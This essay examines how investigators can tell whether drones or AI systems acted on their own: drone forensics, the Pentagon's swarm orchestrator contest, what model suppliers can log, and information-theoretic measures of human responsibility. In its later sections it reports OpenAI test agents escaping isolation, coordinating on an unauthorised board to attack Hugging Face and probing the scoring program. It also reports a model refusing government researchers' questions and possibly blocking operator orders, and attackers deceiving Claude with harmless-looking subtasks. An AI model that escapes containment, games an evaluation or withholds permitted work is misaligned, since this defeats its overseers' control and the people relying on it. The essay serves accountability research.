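Those who say whether a drone acted on its own may have an interest in the answer. A firm that sells autonomy gains if its drone seems to need no pilot. An army accused of an unlawful attack may prefer to say that an officer was in control. A country under attack may gain sympathy by describing the enemy's drones as killer robots. These interests don't make the claims false, but they are a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

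### What a missing part can prove

Kallenborn and Plichta argue in *Sherlock Drone*, an article in the RUSI Journal, that forensic examination of drones can supply some of this evidence. In a shorter version of the argument, Kallenborn writes that inspectors checking for nuclear weapons can look for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, but a simple autonomous weapon needs only ordinary parts and basic programming. He therefore suggests examining drones after use, since armies lose them in large numbers.

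His argument depends on three findings:

- If a drone has no means of receiving commands, that is strong evidence that it operated autonomously.
- If it has no processor suitable for AI, that is strong evidence that it couldn't.
- If it does have such a processor, that isn't conclusive.

A processor found in wreckage can have many uses, such as keeping a drone locked on to a target that an operator picked or helping it navigate when GPS fails. The Nvidia Jetson Orin is also cheap and common. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian investigators have found it in four families of Russian weapons, including a cruise missile, and gives a starting price of $249.

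A likelihood ratio measures how much a finding should change an investigator's mind. It compares how often the finding would turn up if software had selected the target with how often it would turn up if a person had:

likelihood ratio = P(finding, if software selected the target) / P(finding, if a person did)

The investigator multiplies the odds before the finding by this ratio to get the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A high ratio favours selection by software, and a ratio close to zero favours selection by a person.

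Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that software selected the target. The frequencies in this table are invented.

| Finding | Frequency if software selected the target | Frequency if a person did | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No receiver | 30% | 1% | 30 | 88% |
| Receiver | 70% | 99% | 0.71 | 15% |
| No AI processor | 2% | 30% | 0.07 | 2% |
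| AI processor | 98% | 70% | 1.4 | 26% |

A missing receiver raises the odds to 1/4 × 30 = 7.5, which is a probability of 7.5 / 8.5, or 88%. Finding a processor raises the probability only from 20% to 26%, because most of the other drones have one too. Finding none lowers it to 2%, because software that recognises targets on camera can hardly run without one.

The figure of 1% for a missing receiver, however, assumes that nearly every drone whose target a person selected was under live control. A person can also choose a target before take-off, load its coordinates and send a drone that can't receive anything. If 20% of the drones with human-selected targets worked this way, the likelihood ratio would fall from 30 to 1.5 (30 / 20), and the probability would rise only to 27%. A missing receiver is strong evidence that nobody steered the drone during the flight, but much weaker evidence that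 software picked the target.

The examiner also has to check for a fibre-optic connection. A drone controlled through a cable doesn't need an antenna, so an empty antenna socket on its own is weak evidence that the drone flew without an operator.

A drone with no AI processor almost certainly didn't recognise a lorry or a person on camera, but it could still have found a radar by itself. The Harpy, whose design is decades older than today's AI chips, does this by homing in on radar signals.

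### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya, a cheap, mass-produced fixed-wing drone, hit a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The explosion killed a 19-year-old student and two men. In August, the New York Times reported that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators believed people had sent the drone to the petrol station and its software had then picked the exact target, probably propane tanks.

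Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the investigators' evidence. The drones they examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers in the wreckage. The memory wasn't encrypted, so they could see stored terrain images and read code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the drone would attack.

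The missing antennas and the radio silence make a live radio pilot very unlikely. The investigators recognised that this evidence doesn't rule out stored coordinates, but according to Antena 3, they argued that a drone on a pre-programmed route wouldn't need an Nvidia chip.

This answer is only partly convincing. Because the drone had no link to an operator, the chip can't have been there to lock on to a target that someone picked in flight, so it is better evidence of autonomy than it would be on an ordinary drone. But the drone also stayed on course by comparing stored images with the view from its camera, which is a good reason to carry a powerful chip. A drone could navigate this way to a fixed point without choosing a target itself.

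The code is therefore the most important evidence. A drone that only flies to fixed coordinates would have little use for a list of objects to attack. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, nevertheless called the Nvidia module the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). The module may be good evidence of such a programme, but it is poorer evidence of whether the drones in a particular attack acted on their own.

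It is also unclear which drone the code came from. Meduza attributes the unencrypted computer to the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Tu.no reports that Ukraine analysed chips from drones that hadn't exploded, and Tom's Hardware mentions both. Ukrainian officials showed the newspaper's reporters two other drones, but the article doesn't mention the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians. If the code came only from other drones, the officials are inferring, plausibly, that all the drones ran the same software.

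Even if the officials are right about the software, its choice of target may not have led to the deaths. According to Tom's Hardware, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. A person had chosen the petrol station and software had chosen a target there, but the drone might have hit the same wall on its way to any other point at the station.

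The case for autonomy here is still far stronger than in Libya, because several kinds of evidence support it and the newspaper checked part of that evidence. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its module but couldn't say how the module had reached Russia, because the company doesn't track its products after selling them.

### When the wreck can't answer

Attack drones explode on their targets, and some military drones have a self-destruct function to keep their technology from the enemy. Investigators therefore learn most from drones that failed to explode, which may not be typical. For instance, if a new version of the software is less likely to fail, investigators will keep finding the old one.

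Encryption can make a drone's memory unreadable even when it is intact. Kallenborn notes that examiners of common commercial drones may have reference copies of the normal parts and software, but that such copies aren't readily available for military models. The developer is in a much better position because it may hold the decryption key and can compare the recovered software with the version it delivered.

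Whoever recovers unencrypted memory could change it, and both Ukraine and Russia have an interest in what the Zaporizhzhia modules contain. There is no sign that anyone altered them, but outsiders would have more reason to trust the code if an independent examiner had copied the memory as soon as the drone was found and published a hash of the copy. Kallenborn mentions Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that already identifies drone parts and traces their origins.

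The hardest obstacle is that autonomy may be just a setting. "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told The Verge. Suppose the UN panel had recovered an undamaged one in Libya. It would have found a receiver, because the drone has a manual mode, and a processor, because it has an autonomous one. With the invented figures above, the two likelihood ratios almost cancel out:

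0.71 × 1.4 = 0.99

The probability that software had selected the target would stay at about 20%. Reading the program wouldn't help much either, because it would contain both modes. The panel would need a record that survived the crash and showed which mode was on during the attack.

Without such a record, Kallenborn suggests looking for evidence beyond the drone, such as intercepted orders to use autonomous weapons, or the training and written instructions an army needs to use them. This evidence can show that a claim is plausible, but an army can keep its instructions secret. An order that permits autonomous mode also doesn't prove that the operator switched it on.

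## What the supplier of an AI model can see

The company that supplied a swarm's AI model may have records that survive a crash. If the company ran the model on its own servers, its records for drone 7 could include the operator's typed orders and the language model's replies.

Most of the public evidence on what an AI model's supplier can see comes from the United States, where the Pentagon is paying companies to develop drone swarm software and has spent much of 2026 in court with one of its AI suppliers.

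### The Pentagon's orchestrator contest

On 13 January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator contest with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, offering up to $100 million in prizes. Its announcement, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), calls for software that turns a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into instructions for vehicles of any make. The software should let commanders use plain language instead of clicking through menus.

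Companies had until 25 January to apply. The contest runs in rounds of increasing difficulty. A company that fails a round is eliminated, and nobody can join after the first round starts. *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (Bloomberg, in ThePrint, 2026) describes five phases, which begin with software alone and move on to real vehicles. Later phases add "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", so a program that moves boats at the start may be running an attack by the end.

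Another Bloomberg report, *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition*, published in the Los Angeles Times, said the contest would last six months, but it was still running after ten. On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme and would publish the results once the contest ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov adds that evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload. An official from Project Agincourt, a Pentagon drone effort, said the orchestrator "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". Neither Newsroom America nor ExecutiveGov reports how often the software misunderstood an order.

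Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* quotes two requirements that matter for attribution from the contest's guidance for companies. The orchestrator must cope with an unreliable connection and may eventually have to run without access to remote (cloud) servers. It must also show operators what the vehicles are doing and whether they can be reached, "preventing false assumptions of control". An operator who presses "stop" on a dead link might later testify honestly that they were in control. A record of what the screen displayed about the link would help an investigator judge that testimony.

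AI Spectrum India, a secondary source, reports that entries must also produce "robust logs for oversight and review". If that is right, the Pentagon or the company that runs the orchestrator would normally hold those logs, and the model's supplier would need permission to see them.

A related experiment shows why such records would be useful. Five days before the contest opened, the Pentagon had one "brain" drone lead three attack drones against simulated tanks. The narrator of the official video says "the leader drone will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator designated the targets. Both accounts could be true if the operator marked the tanks and the leader then found them again with its camera, but someone who saw only the video would probably conclude that software chose the targets.

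### One sentence, twelve commands

The entry that Bloomberg describes in most detail came from a group of companies led by Applied Intuition, a defence contractor. Applied Intuition was to supply the operator's interface and some of the digital commands. Noda AI was to supply the orchestration software that controls the drones, and Sierra Nevada Corporation was to handle the integration. A diagram in the proposal puts OpenAI's software between the human operator and the machine, in a section labelled "Orchestrator". Two people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI's software would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no role in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or choosing targets.

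One of the Pentagon's sample orders is "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east". A USV is an uncrewed surface vessel, or drone boat, and a pod is a group of them. Suppose there are three pods of four boats near San Diego, at a latitude of 33 degrees north. The order might pass through the system like this:

| Stage | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | The operator's voice | The sentence as text |
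| Language model | The sentence, with a list of the available vehicles | Task: move; vehicles: all boats; distance: 5,000 metres; direction: 90 degrees |
| Orchestration software | That instruction and the position of each boat | Twelve commands, each with its own destination |
| Autopilot on each boat | One destination | Rudder and throttle settings |

A degree of longitude is about 111.3 kilometres at the equator and shrinks with the cosine of the latitude, so the orchestration software calculates

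5 / (111.3 × cos 33°) = 0.054 degrees

It adds this to each boat's longitude and leaves the latitude unchanged. The operator has spoken one sentence, and each of the twelve boats has received a different command that doesn't contain the operator's words.

If the boats go west instead, the records from each stage show where the error occurred. A direction of 270 degrees in the second row means the language model mistranslated the order. If that row is correct and the destinations are wrong, the error is in the orchestration software. The model's supplier can see at most the second row, so it can help determine whether its model made the error but can't tell what the boats did afterwards.

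Even in this simple order, the operator didn't give a speed or a route, or say whether "all" includes a boat that is recharging. In *Team Players*, an article in a maritime magazine, Strachan warns that language models tend to fill such gaps with assumptions and that small differences in wording could change an order's meaning. If the model includes the recharging boat, it has made a small decision while doing what the companies call translation.

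The gaps are larger for another of the contest's sample orders, which tells vehicles to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A program has to determine what counts as a threat. If a boat sets off twenty minutes later, the operator gave the standing instruction and the software determined that the condition had been met. The supplier's record might show how the model rewrote the order, but it would show the radar reading that triggered the departure only if the orchestrator had sent that reading to the model.

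Some orchestrators do keep consulting the model. Scout AI, an American company, describes a product called Fury that reads each vehicle's technical documentation and writes instructions in the format the vehicle understands. According to Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control*, Fury also monitors the mission and changes the plan as the situation develops. An hour-long mission might then begin with one request from a person and continue with hundreds from the orchestrator. To tell them apart, the supplier would need the orchestrator to label each request with its origin, because a program can send a sentence identical to one typed by an operator.

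### Three ways to supply a model

What the supplier can see depends mainly on who runs the computers. In one arrangement, the customer sends requests to a model on servers that the supplier controls. In another, the supplier delivers its model to a closed network, such as one for classified work, where the customer or a cloud company runs it. In a third, the supplier publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

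| What the supplier can see | Supplier's own cloud | Customer's closed network | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes, if the contract lets it keep them | Only what the customer shares | Only what the user shares |
| Outputs | Yes, on the same condition | Only what the customer shares | Only what the user shares |
| Timing | When each request arrived and each reply left | Only what the customer shares | Only what the user shares |
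| Identity behind a request | The account or key, but not necessarily the person | Which customer has the model | Often not even who has a copy |

A log from the supplier's own cloud could do much to explain why drone 7 turned at 14:02:31. If it shows that someone typed "check that lorry" at 14:02:26 and that the model replied two seconds later by assigning the lorry to drone 7, that would be good evidence of a live command. If the last request was an instruction at 13:35 to search for anything unusual, the operator probably didn't order the turn through the language model. But the operator could still have clicked on the lorry in the ground station, and that command would never have reached the supplier.

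A cloud supplier can tell which account sent a request, but an orchestrator would probably use one account for all its operators and for its own automatic requests. Like a shared signing key, the login would then not show which operator sent a request, or whether a person sent it at all.

"Cloud" is also a misleading label, because a closed network can run on cloud servers, as it does for Anthropic's model at the Pentagon. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports an April 2026 court filing in which the company said it had no visibility, technical ability or "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed its technology. In another filing, an Anthropic executive stated that the company can't read military users' prompts and can send updates only with the approval of the government and the cloud provider.

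Anthropic had a strong interest in making this claim, because the government was accusing it of being able to interfere with military operations. Two months earlier, it had an interest in claiming the opposite, that it could tell whether the Pentagon was respecting its usage rules. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* quotes one anonymous source who doubted that the company could see enough to be comfortable with every use, and another who insisted that it did have visibility. These accounts are compatible if the Pentagon or Palantir, the contractor through which Anthropic supplied the model, was passing on some information about its use. Anthropic would then see only what the customer chose to share, and the customer could withhold information about the mission in question.

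The court filing deserves more weight than the anonymous remarks, partly because Anthropic's opponent accepted some of it. S&P Global reports that a government lawyer at a California hearing did not dispute that Anthropic can't alter the model or cut off access once it is on government systems. That concession does not cover whether Anthropic can see the requests.

The supplier sees least when the model is open-weight, but an investigator may be better off than with a secret model. If the company that runs the model records every prompt and reply, an outside examiner can download the same files, enter the same prompt and see whether the model gives the recorded reply. Language models usually choose words with some randomness, so the log also has to contain the settings and the random starting number. Even then, small differences between processors can change a reply. If the company kept no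 log, the published files don't help, because they don't record what anyone has asked.

### What OpenAI says it can verify

On 28 February 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that it would supply its models for classified work at the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. One of its three limits forbids using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and involve staff with security clearance. It said this would let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon was respecting the limits, partly by running classifiers, programs that look for forbidden uses.

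If OpenAI can see the requests, it is in a better position than the one Anthropic described in court. A classifier could flag a request to rank a list of people as targets, but many important requests would look harmless. "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east" reads the same in an exercise and in the last minutes before an attack, and it doesn't show whether the boats are armed. A classifier also can't tell from the model's reply whether a person will approve the next step, because that happens in someone else's software. OpenAI could therefore verify the requests and its model's replies, but would need Pentagon records to verify who made the final decision to use a weapon.

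OpenAI also says that it keeps cleared staff "in the loop". These are engineers and safety researchers who help with the deployment, and OpenAI doesn't claim that they approve individual attacks.

The contract sets a narrower limit than the one OpenAI describes. It bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The scope of this ban depends on those rules, and the contract cites the Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so the Pentagon couldn't loosen the limit by rewriting its policy. OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but it would first have to detect the breach.

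None of this monitoring covers the OpenAI model in the orchestrator contest. According to Bloomberg's report in the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI's name appeared on at least two of the selected entries, and one person familiar with the matter said only the open-source version of its model would be provided. A company that runs such a model on its own computers doesn't send its requests through OpenAI's cloud, so OpenAI's classifiers don't process them.

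OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company hadn't submitted a bid and would be only minimally involved. Two existing partners had chosen to include the open-source model in their entries. If either won, OpenAI would ensure that any use of its tools followed its usage policies.

The two positions are consistent, because the February agreement covers OpenAI's classified cloud service and the contest entries came from other companies. But the verification claim doesn't apply to the contest, where OpenAI's technology is closest to a swarm. To keep the spokesperson's promise there, OpenAI would have to rely on its partners' accounts or negotiate access to their logs.

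### Does an autonomous weapon need a model on board?

OpenAI has a second argument for why its agreement can't lead to autonomous weapons. It says that powering a fully autonomous weapon "would require edge deployment", which means running the model on or near the weapon, and that its contract allows only cloud deployment.

If a cloud model took two seconds to reply, a drone diving at 30 metres per second would travel 60 metres in that time, so the model couldn't steer it on to a moving lorry. Jamming could also cut the connection. A drone that has to recognise and hit a target without a radio link, like the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia, needs its software on board.

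However, a weapon that still has a link can be autonomous. Drone 7 could send a picture of the farmland to a model in the cloud. The model picks out the lorry, the orchestrator orders drone 7 to attack it, and a simple guidance unit on the drone controls the dive. A two-second delay hardly matters if the lorry is parked. The drone attacks a target that no person chose, without carrying a large AI model. The guidance unit could come from another supplier, as it does on some Pasika drones.

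Cloud-only supply makes autonomous weapons impractical if they have to keep working when the enemy jams them. It doesn't stop a cloud model from selecting targets for drones that are still connected. To prevent that, OpenAI has to rely on the contract, its classifiers and its staff. It at least has a chance of seeing the requests, which it wouldn't with a model on the drone.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with the contest because, according to its guidance, the orchestrator may eventually have to run at the edge. A company planning for that has a good reason to choose an open-weight model.

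### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic entered the contest too. People familiar with its proposal told Bloomberg that its Claude model would have translated a commander's intent into digital instructions and coordinated the fleet, without choosing targets or making decisions about weapons. The company didn't think this broke its own rule against fully autonomous weapons, because a human could monitor the system and stop it. That person would be a human on the loop if a stop order could arrive in time. The Pentagon didn't select the proposal, and Bloomberg couldn't find out why.

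The Pentagon selected Google's bid, but Google withdrew after an internal ethics review, Richman (2026) reports in *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms*. Kim adds in *구글, 미 국방부 드론 기술 개발 경쟁 프로그램서 자진 철회* that Google notified the Pentagon of its withdrawal on 11 February and gave a lack of resources as its official reason.

A joint entry from SpaceX and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, also got through. xAI has taken the most permissive position of the four. A source told Axios in February that xAI had accepted "all lawful use" of its models at any level of classification, and the company didn't respond to requests for comment. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches high-stakes AI drone swarm challenge* contrasts the entry with Musk's earlier argument that AI shouldn't become a new tool for killing without meaningful human oversight. Accepting all lawful use doesn't determine what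 the supplier can see, but a supplier that sets few limits of its own has less reason to demand records that would show whether the customer kept to them.

Anthropic refused the same terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 27 February and 3 March 2026, the government designated the company a supply chain risk and restricted military contractors from using its products. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws.

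Anthropic won the first case in August. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record justifying its actions "slim" and found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026), and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The case was still open in November.

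*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that by the time the appeals court ruled, the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. The judges upheld the designation two to one, finding it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. If the same arrangement applied to drone 7, an investigator could largely rule out live interference by the supplier, but would still have to check which version of the model was running and whether an update had changed how it interpreted orders.

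Training can also affect a mission long after the supplier has lost contact with the model. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, mentions evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during a live operation could cost lives. In a swarm, a refusal might look like a fault. If the operator ordered drone 7 to approach a lorry and the model refused to pass the order on, the drone would keep flying along its lane, and the autopilot's log would contain neither an error nor the command. Only a record of the model's reply would show that the order had reached the software and been stopped there by a limit the supplier had trained into the model months earlier.

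### How OpenAI traced an attack to its own agents

The best-documented attempts by AI companies to work out who or what was in control are investigations of cyberattacks by software agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out a series of actions. In both cases below, the company had records of its own model's activity, so the cases show what a supplier can do under favourable conditions.

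Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was attacked between 11 and 13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack on 16 July. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that a swarm of its own agents had likely carried it out. The agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking skills.

Establishing what the agents had done as a group took longer. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

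These counts were possible because the messages had survived. A drone swarm's messages would survive only if the drones logged them and enough drones came back. OpenAI was also investigating agents in its own test, whereas a supplier whose customer runs the model on a closed network would first have to persuade the customer to hand over the records. With an open-weight model, the supplier might not know whom to ask.

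A week is soon enough to assign responsibility but too late to intervene, because a small attack drone's flight is over within an hour or so. To stop a swarm during its mission, even a supplier with full access would need automatic checks that work in seconds and can tell an unauthorised action from an unusual order.

### How Anthropic estimated the human share of a spying campaign

In the second case, people were certainly involved, but it was hard to tell how much they had directed. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude. Over about ten days it worked out the extent of the operation and banned the accounts it identified. Its November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had targeted about thirty organisations.

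Anthropic estimated from its usage records that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. Humans had stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from exploring a target to attacking it. The speed of the requests supported this estimate, because at its peak the system made thousands of them, often several per second, which is faster than a person could type. Anthropic also had the content of the requests, so it could see what each one was for.

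The records still had limits. The attackers told the model that they were doing legitimate security testing and split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic had to put these together before the purpose became clear. An orchestrator would split up a military order routinely, without anyone trying to deceive the supplier. A cloud company might see separate requests to identify vehicles, plan a route and assign a drone, possibly from different accounts, and never see the order to attack.

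Anthropic could also see only the part of the operation that used Claude. The attackers may have discussed each step among themselves or done some of the work with other tools, and none of that would appear in Claude's records. The estimate may therefore understate the human share. Anthropic published the percentage without the underlying records, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

The 80 to 90% figure is also a share of the work, and most of the work in such a campaign is routine. If a person chose the targets and approved each major step, the AI could have done nine tenths of the work while the person made most of the important decisions.

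## Measuring how much the operator decided

A person's share of the work can understate their influence, but a logged approval can make that influence look greater than it was. For example, if the software recommends that drone 7 attack the lorry and the operator presses "approve", the log records a human decision, even if the operator would have approved any recommendation.

A long series of log entries can at least show how closely an operator's decisions follow the software's advice, though a single entry can't show whether the operator considered an approval or gave it automatically. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, turned this idea into a number between 0 and 1, with autonomous weapons as their main example.

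### The ResQu formula

The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an outcome has several possible values, each with a probability p, its entropy is

H = −Σ p × log2(p)

The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that always lands on heads has an entropy of 0, because nobody is in doubt about the result. Douer and Meyer define the human share of an outcome as

Resp(Z) = H(Z / Y1 … Ym, Ya, Ys) / H(Z)

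Z is the action the system finally carries out, such as a strike or no strike. Y1 to Ym are the automation's readings, Ya is its analysis and Ys is the action it selected. The slash inside the brackets means "given". The top line is the uncertainty about Z that remains once all the Y terms are known, and the bottom line is the total uncertainty about Z. The share is 0 if the Y terms are enough to predict the action every time, and 1 if they don't help predict it at all.

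The formula is simpler if the software only recommends a strike or advises against one, and the operator has the final say:

human share = H(Z / Y) / H(Z)

Suppose the software recommends a strike in half of all cases. The operator departs from its advice 20% of the time, in both directions alike, refusing a fifth of the recommended strikes and ordering a strike in a fifth of the other cases. Strikes still happen half the time, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. For someone who knows the advice, the remaining uncertainty is that of an 80:20 chance:

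−(0.2 × log2(0.2) + 0.8 × log2(0.8)) = 0.72

| How often the operator departs from the advice | Human share |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.08 |

An operator who departs from one recommendation in twenty has a share of 0.29, because it is hard to predict which recommendation that will be. The share is therefore different from the percentage of decisions the operator changed, which here is 5%.

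### When a rational operator defers

Douer and Meyer also calculated the share a perfectly rational operator would have. They treat the operator and the software as two detectors with separate sources of information, each with some ability to tell targets from other objects. A rational operator defers to a much better detector, so in their example the human share drops below 20% once the software is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and it is close to zero at three times.

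The operator should defer less to software whose designers weighed mistakes differently than the operator does, for instance by accepting more false alarms. With software three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share of the decision rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50% when the two used very different thresholds for calling something a target.

Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". In a later paper they cite the example of an operator in an isolated room who presses a button to authorise fire whenever a light comes on, and so contributes nothing to the choice.

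In the model, a human in the loop and a human on the loop can have the same share of the decision. That result depends on ignoring how long the operator has to decide. An operator with three seconds to stop an attack may appear to agree with the software only because time ran out.

### Influence and judgement

The formula measures the operator's influence, which can be exercised without any judgement. An operator who ignored the advice and tossed a coin would have a share of 1, the highest possible. One who always did the opposite of what the software advised would have a share of 0, because the advice would still predict every action. A careful operator who studied each video and agreed with good advice 99% of the time would have a share of 0.08, and so would one who never looked at the screen and pressed the wrong button once in a hundred cases.

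Douer and Meyer describe their measure as one of causal responsibility, averaged over many decisions. It can't be calculated for a single attack, which has only one piece of advice and one action. They address both problems in a later paper, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), with two measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the operator's own observations. The other estimates how reasonable the chosen action was:

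reasonability = e^U(chosen action) / e^U(best action)

U is an action's expected value, given what the operator knew at the time. In the paper's worked example, a warning system flags an object as genuine. The flag alone would put the probability that the object is genuine at 72%, while the operator's own observation alone would put it at 1%. Together they give 8%, so the operator rejects the object, which turns out to be genuine.

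By the first measure, ResQu, the operator contributed 79% of the information. Rejecting the object had an expected value of 7.6 points and accepting it −8.4, so the rejection gets a reasonability score of 1, even though it was wrong. Accepting the object would have scored almost 0. An operator who overrode advice at random would therefore often score very low on reasonability, despite a high ResQu share.

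This calculation is an improvement, but it requires someone to put a value on each outcome, including the death of a civilian. The result also depends on the units. If an action is worth a quarter of a point less than the best one, its reasonability is 0.78. Multiplying all the values by ten lowers it to 0.08, although the choice is the same. The calculation assumes, too, that the operator made the best use of the available information. An investigator who enters everything on the screen may therefore credit the operator with studying a video that the operator never looked at.

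*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) also accounts for the quality of a decision. It measures blame by comparing the decision with what the best decision policy would have done, then discounts that blame based on the cost of making the decision.

### Credit for an earlier order

Standing instructions also complicate the measurement. An operator who draws a kill box and does nothing more has chosen where the attack can happen, but their ResQu share of the attack is 0 because the software's analysis already includes the box.

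*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) calculates the human share of an output by dividing the information that the human input supplies about the output by the total information in it. The paper applies this formula to generated content, but it also works for an attack. Suppose that the software was equally likely to attack any of 64 vehicles, and the operator ordered it to attack one inside a box containing eight of them. Picking one vehicle out of 64 takes 6 bits of information. Picking one out of the eight takes 3, so the operator's order supplied the other 3 bits, or half of the total.

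The result depends on the list of 64 vehicles, so a developer could make the human share look larger by lengthening the list. The formula also credits the operator equally for excluding a tank and for excluding a school bus.

### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer tested whether people behave as the model predicts. They ran two experiments at Tel Aviv University, with 60 students in the first and 30 in the second. In each trial, the students acted as factory inspectors and either accepted a rectangle as intact or rejected it as defective. Defective rectangles tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green square showed an automatic classifier's result. The students won or lost points and learned after every trial whether they had been right.

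Each student worked with two classifiers for 100 trials each, and only the last 50 with each counted. In the first experiment, half the students had an easy version of the task and half had a hard one. One classifier was right 69% of the time and the other 87%. In the second experiment, every student had the hard version, and both classifiers were good at telling the items apart. But one had been set to flag items very readily to avoid missing defects, so it wrongly flagged 65% of the intact items.

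The researchers compared the share the model predicted for a rational person, the share measured from the students' choices, and the students' ratings of how responsible they felt, from 1 to 7.

| Students' task and classifier | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, weaker classifier | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard task, better classifier | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
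| Easy task, weaker classifier | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy task, better classifier | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard task, better classifier (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard task, classifier with many false alarms (second experiment) | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The calculated and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98, though this compares only six group averages. The model was far off when students with the hard task had the better classifier. They should have followed it almost every time, but they overestimated their own ability and often overruled it. In the first experiment, this larger human share made their decisions worse than if they had ignored the rectangles and obeyed the coloured square.

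The students' sense of responsibility also followed their measured share quite closely, but it depended more on how good they thought the classifier was than on how much they had contributed. If operators judge their responsibility in a similar way, one who says after an attack that "the software decided that" may partly be expressing an opinion of how good the software is.

Outside observers may have their own bias. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped the roles of a human and an AI. In one version, the AI told the human to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the human did so. Participants judged the human to be more of a cause, and more to blame, than an AI in the same role. Calculating the operator's share of the decisions could be a useful check on such judgments.

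The students were mostly engineering undergraduates, and they made one simple decision at a time. Their results support the model for that task, but an operator with several drones in the air has much less opportunity to learn when to trust the software.

### What people notice when they supervise several drones

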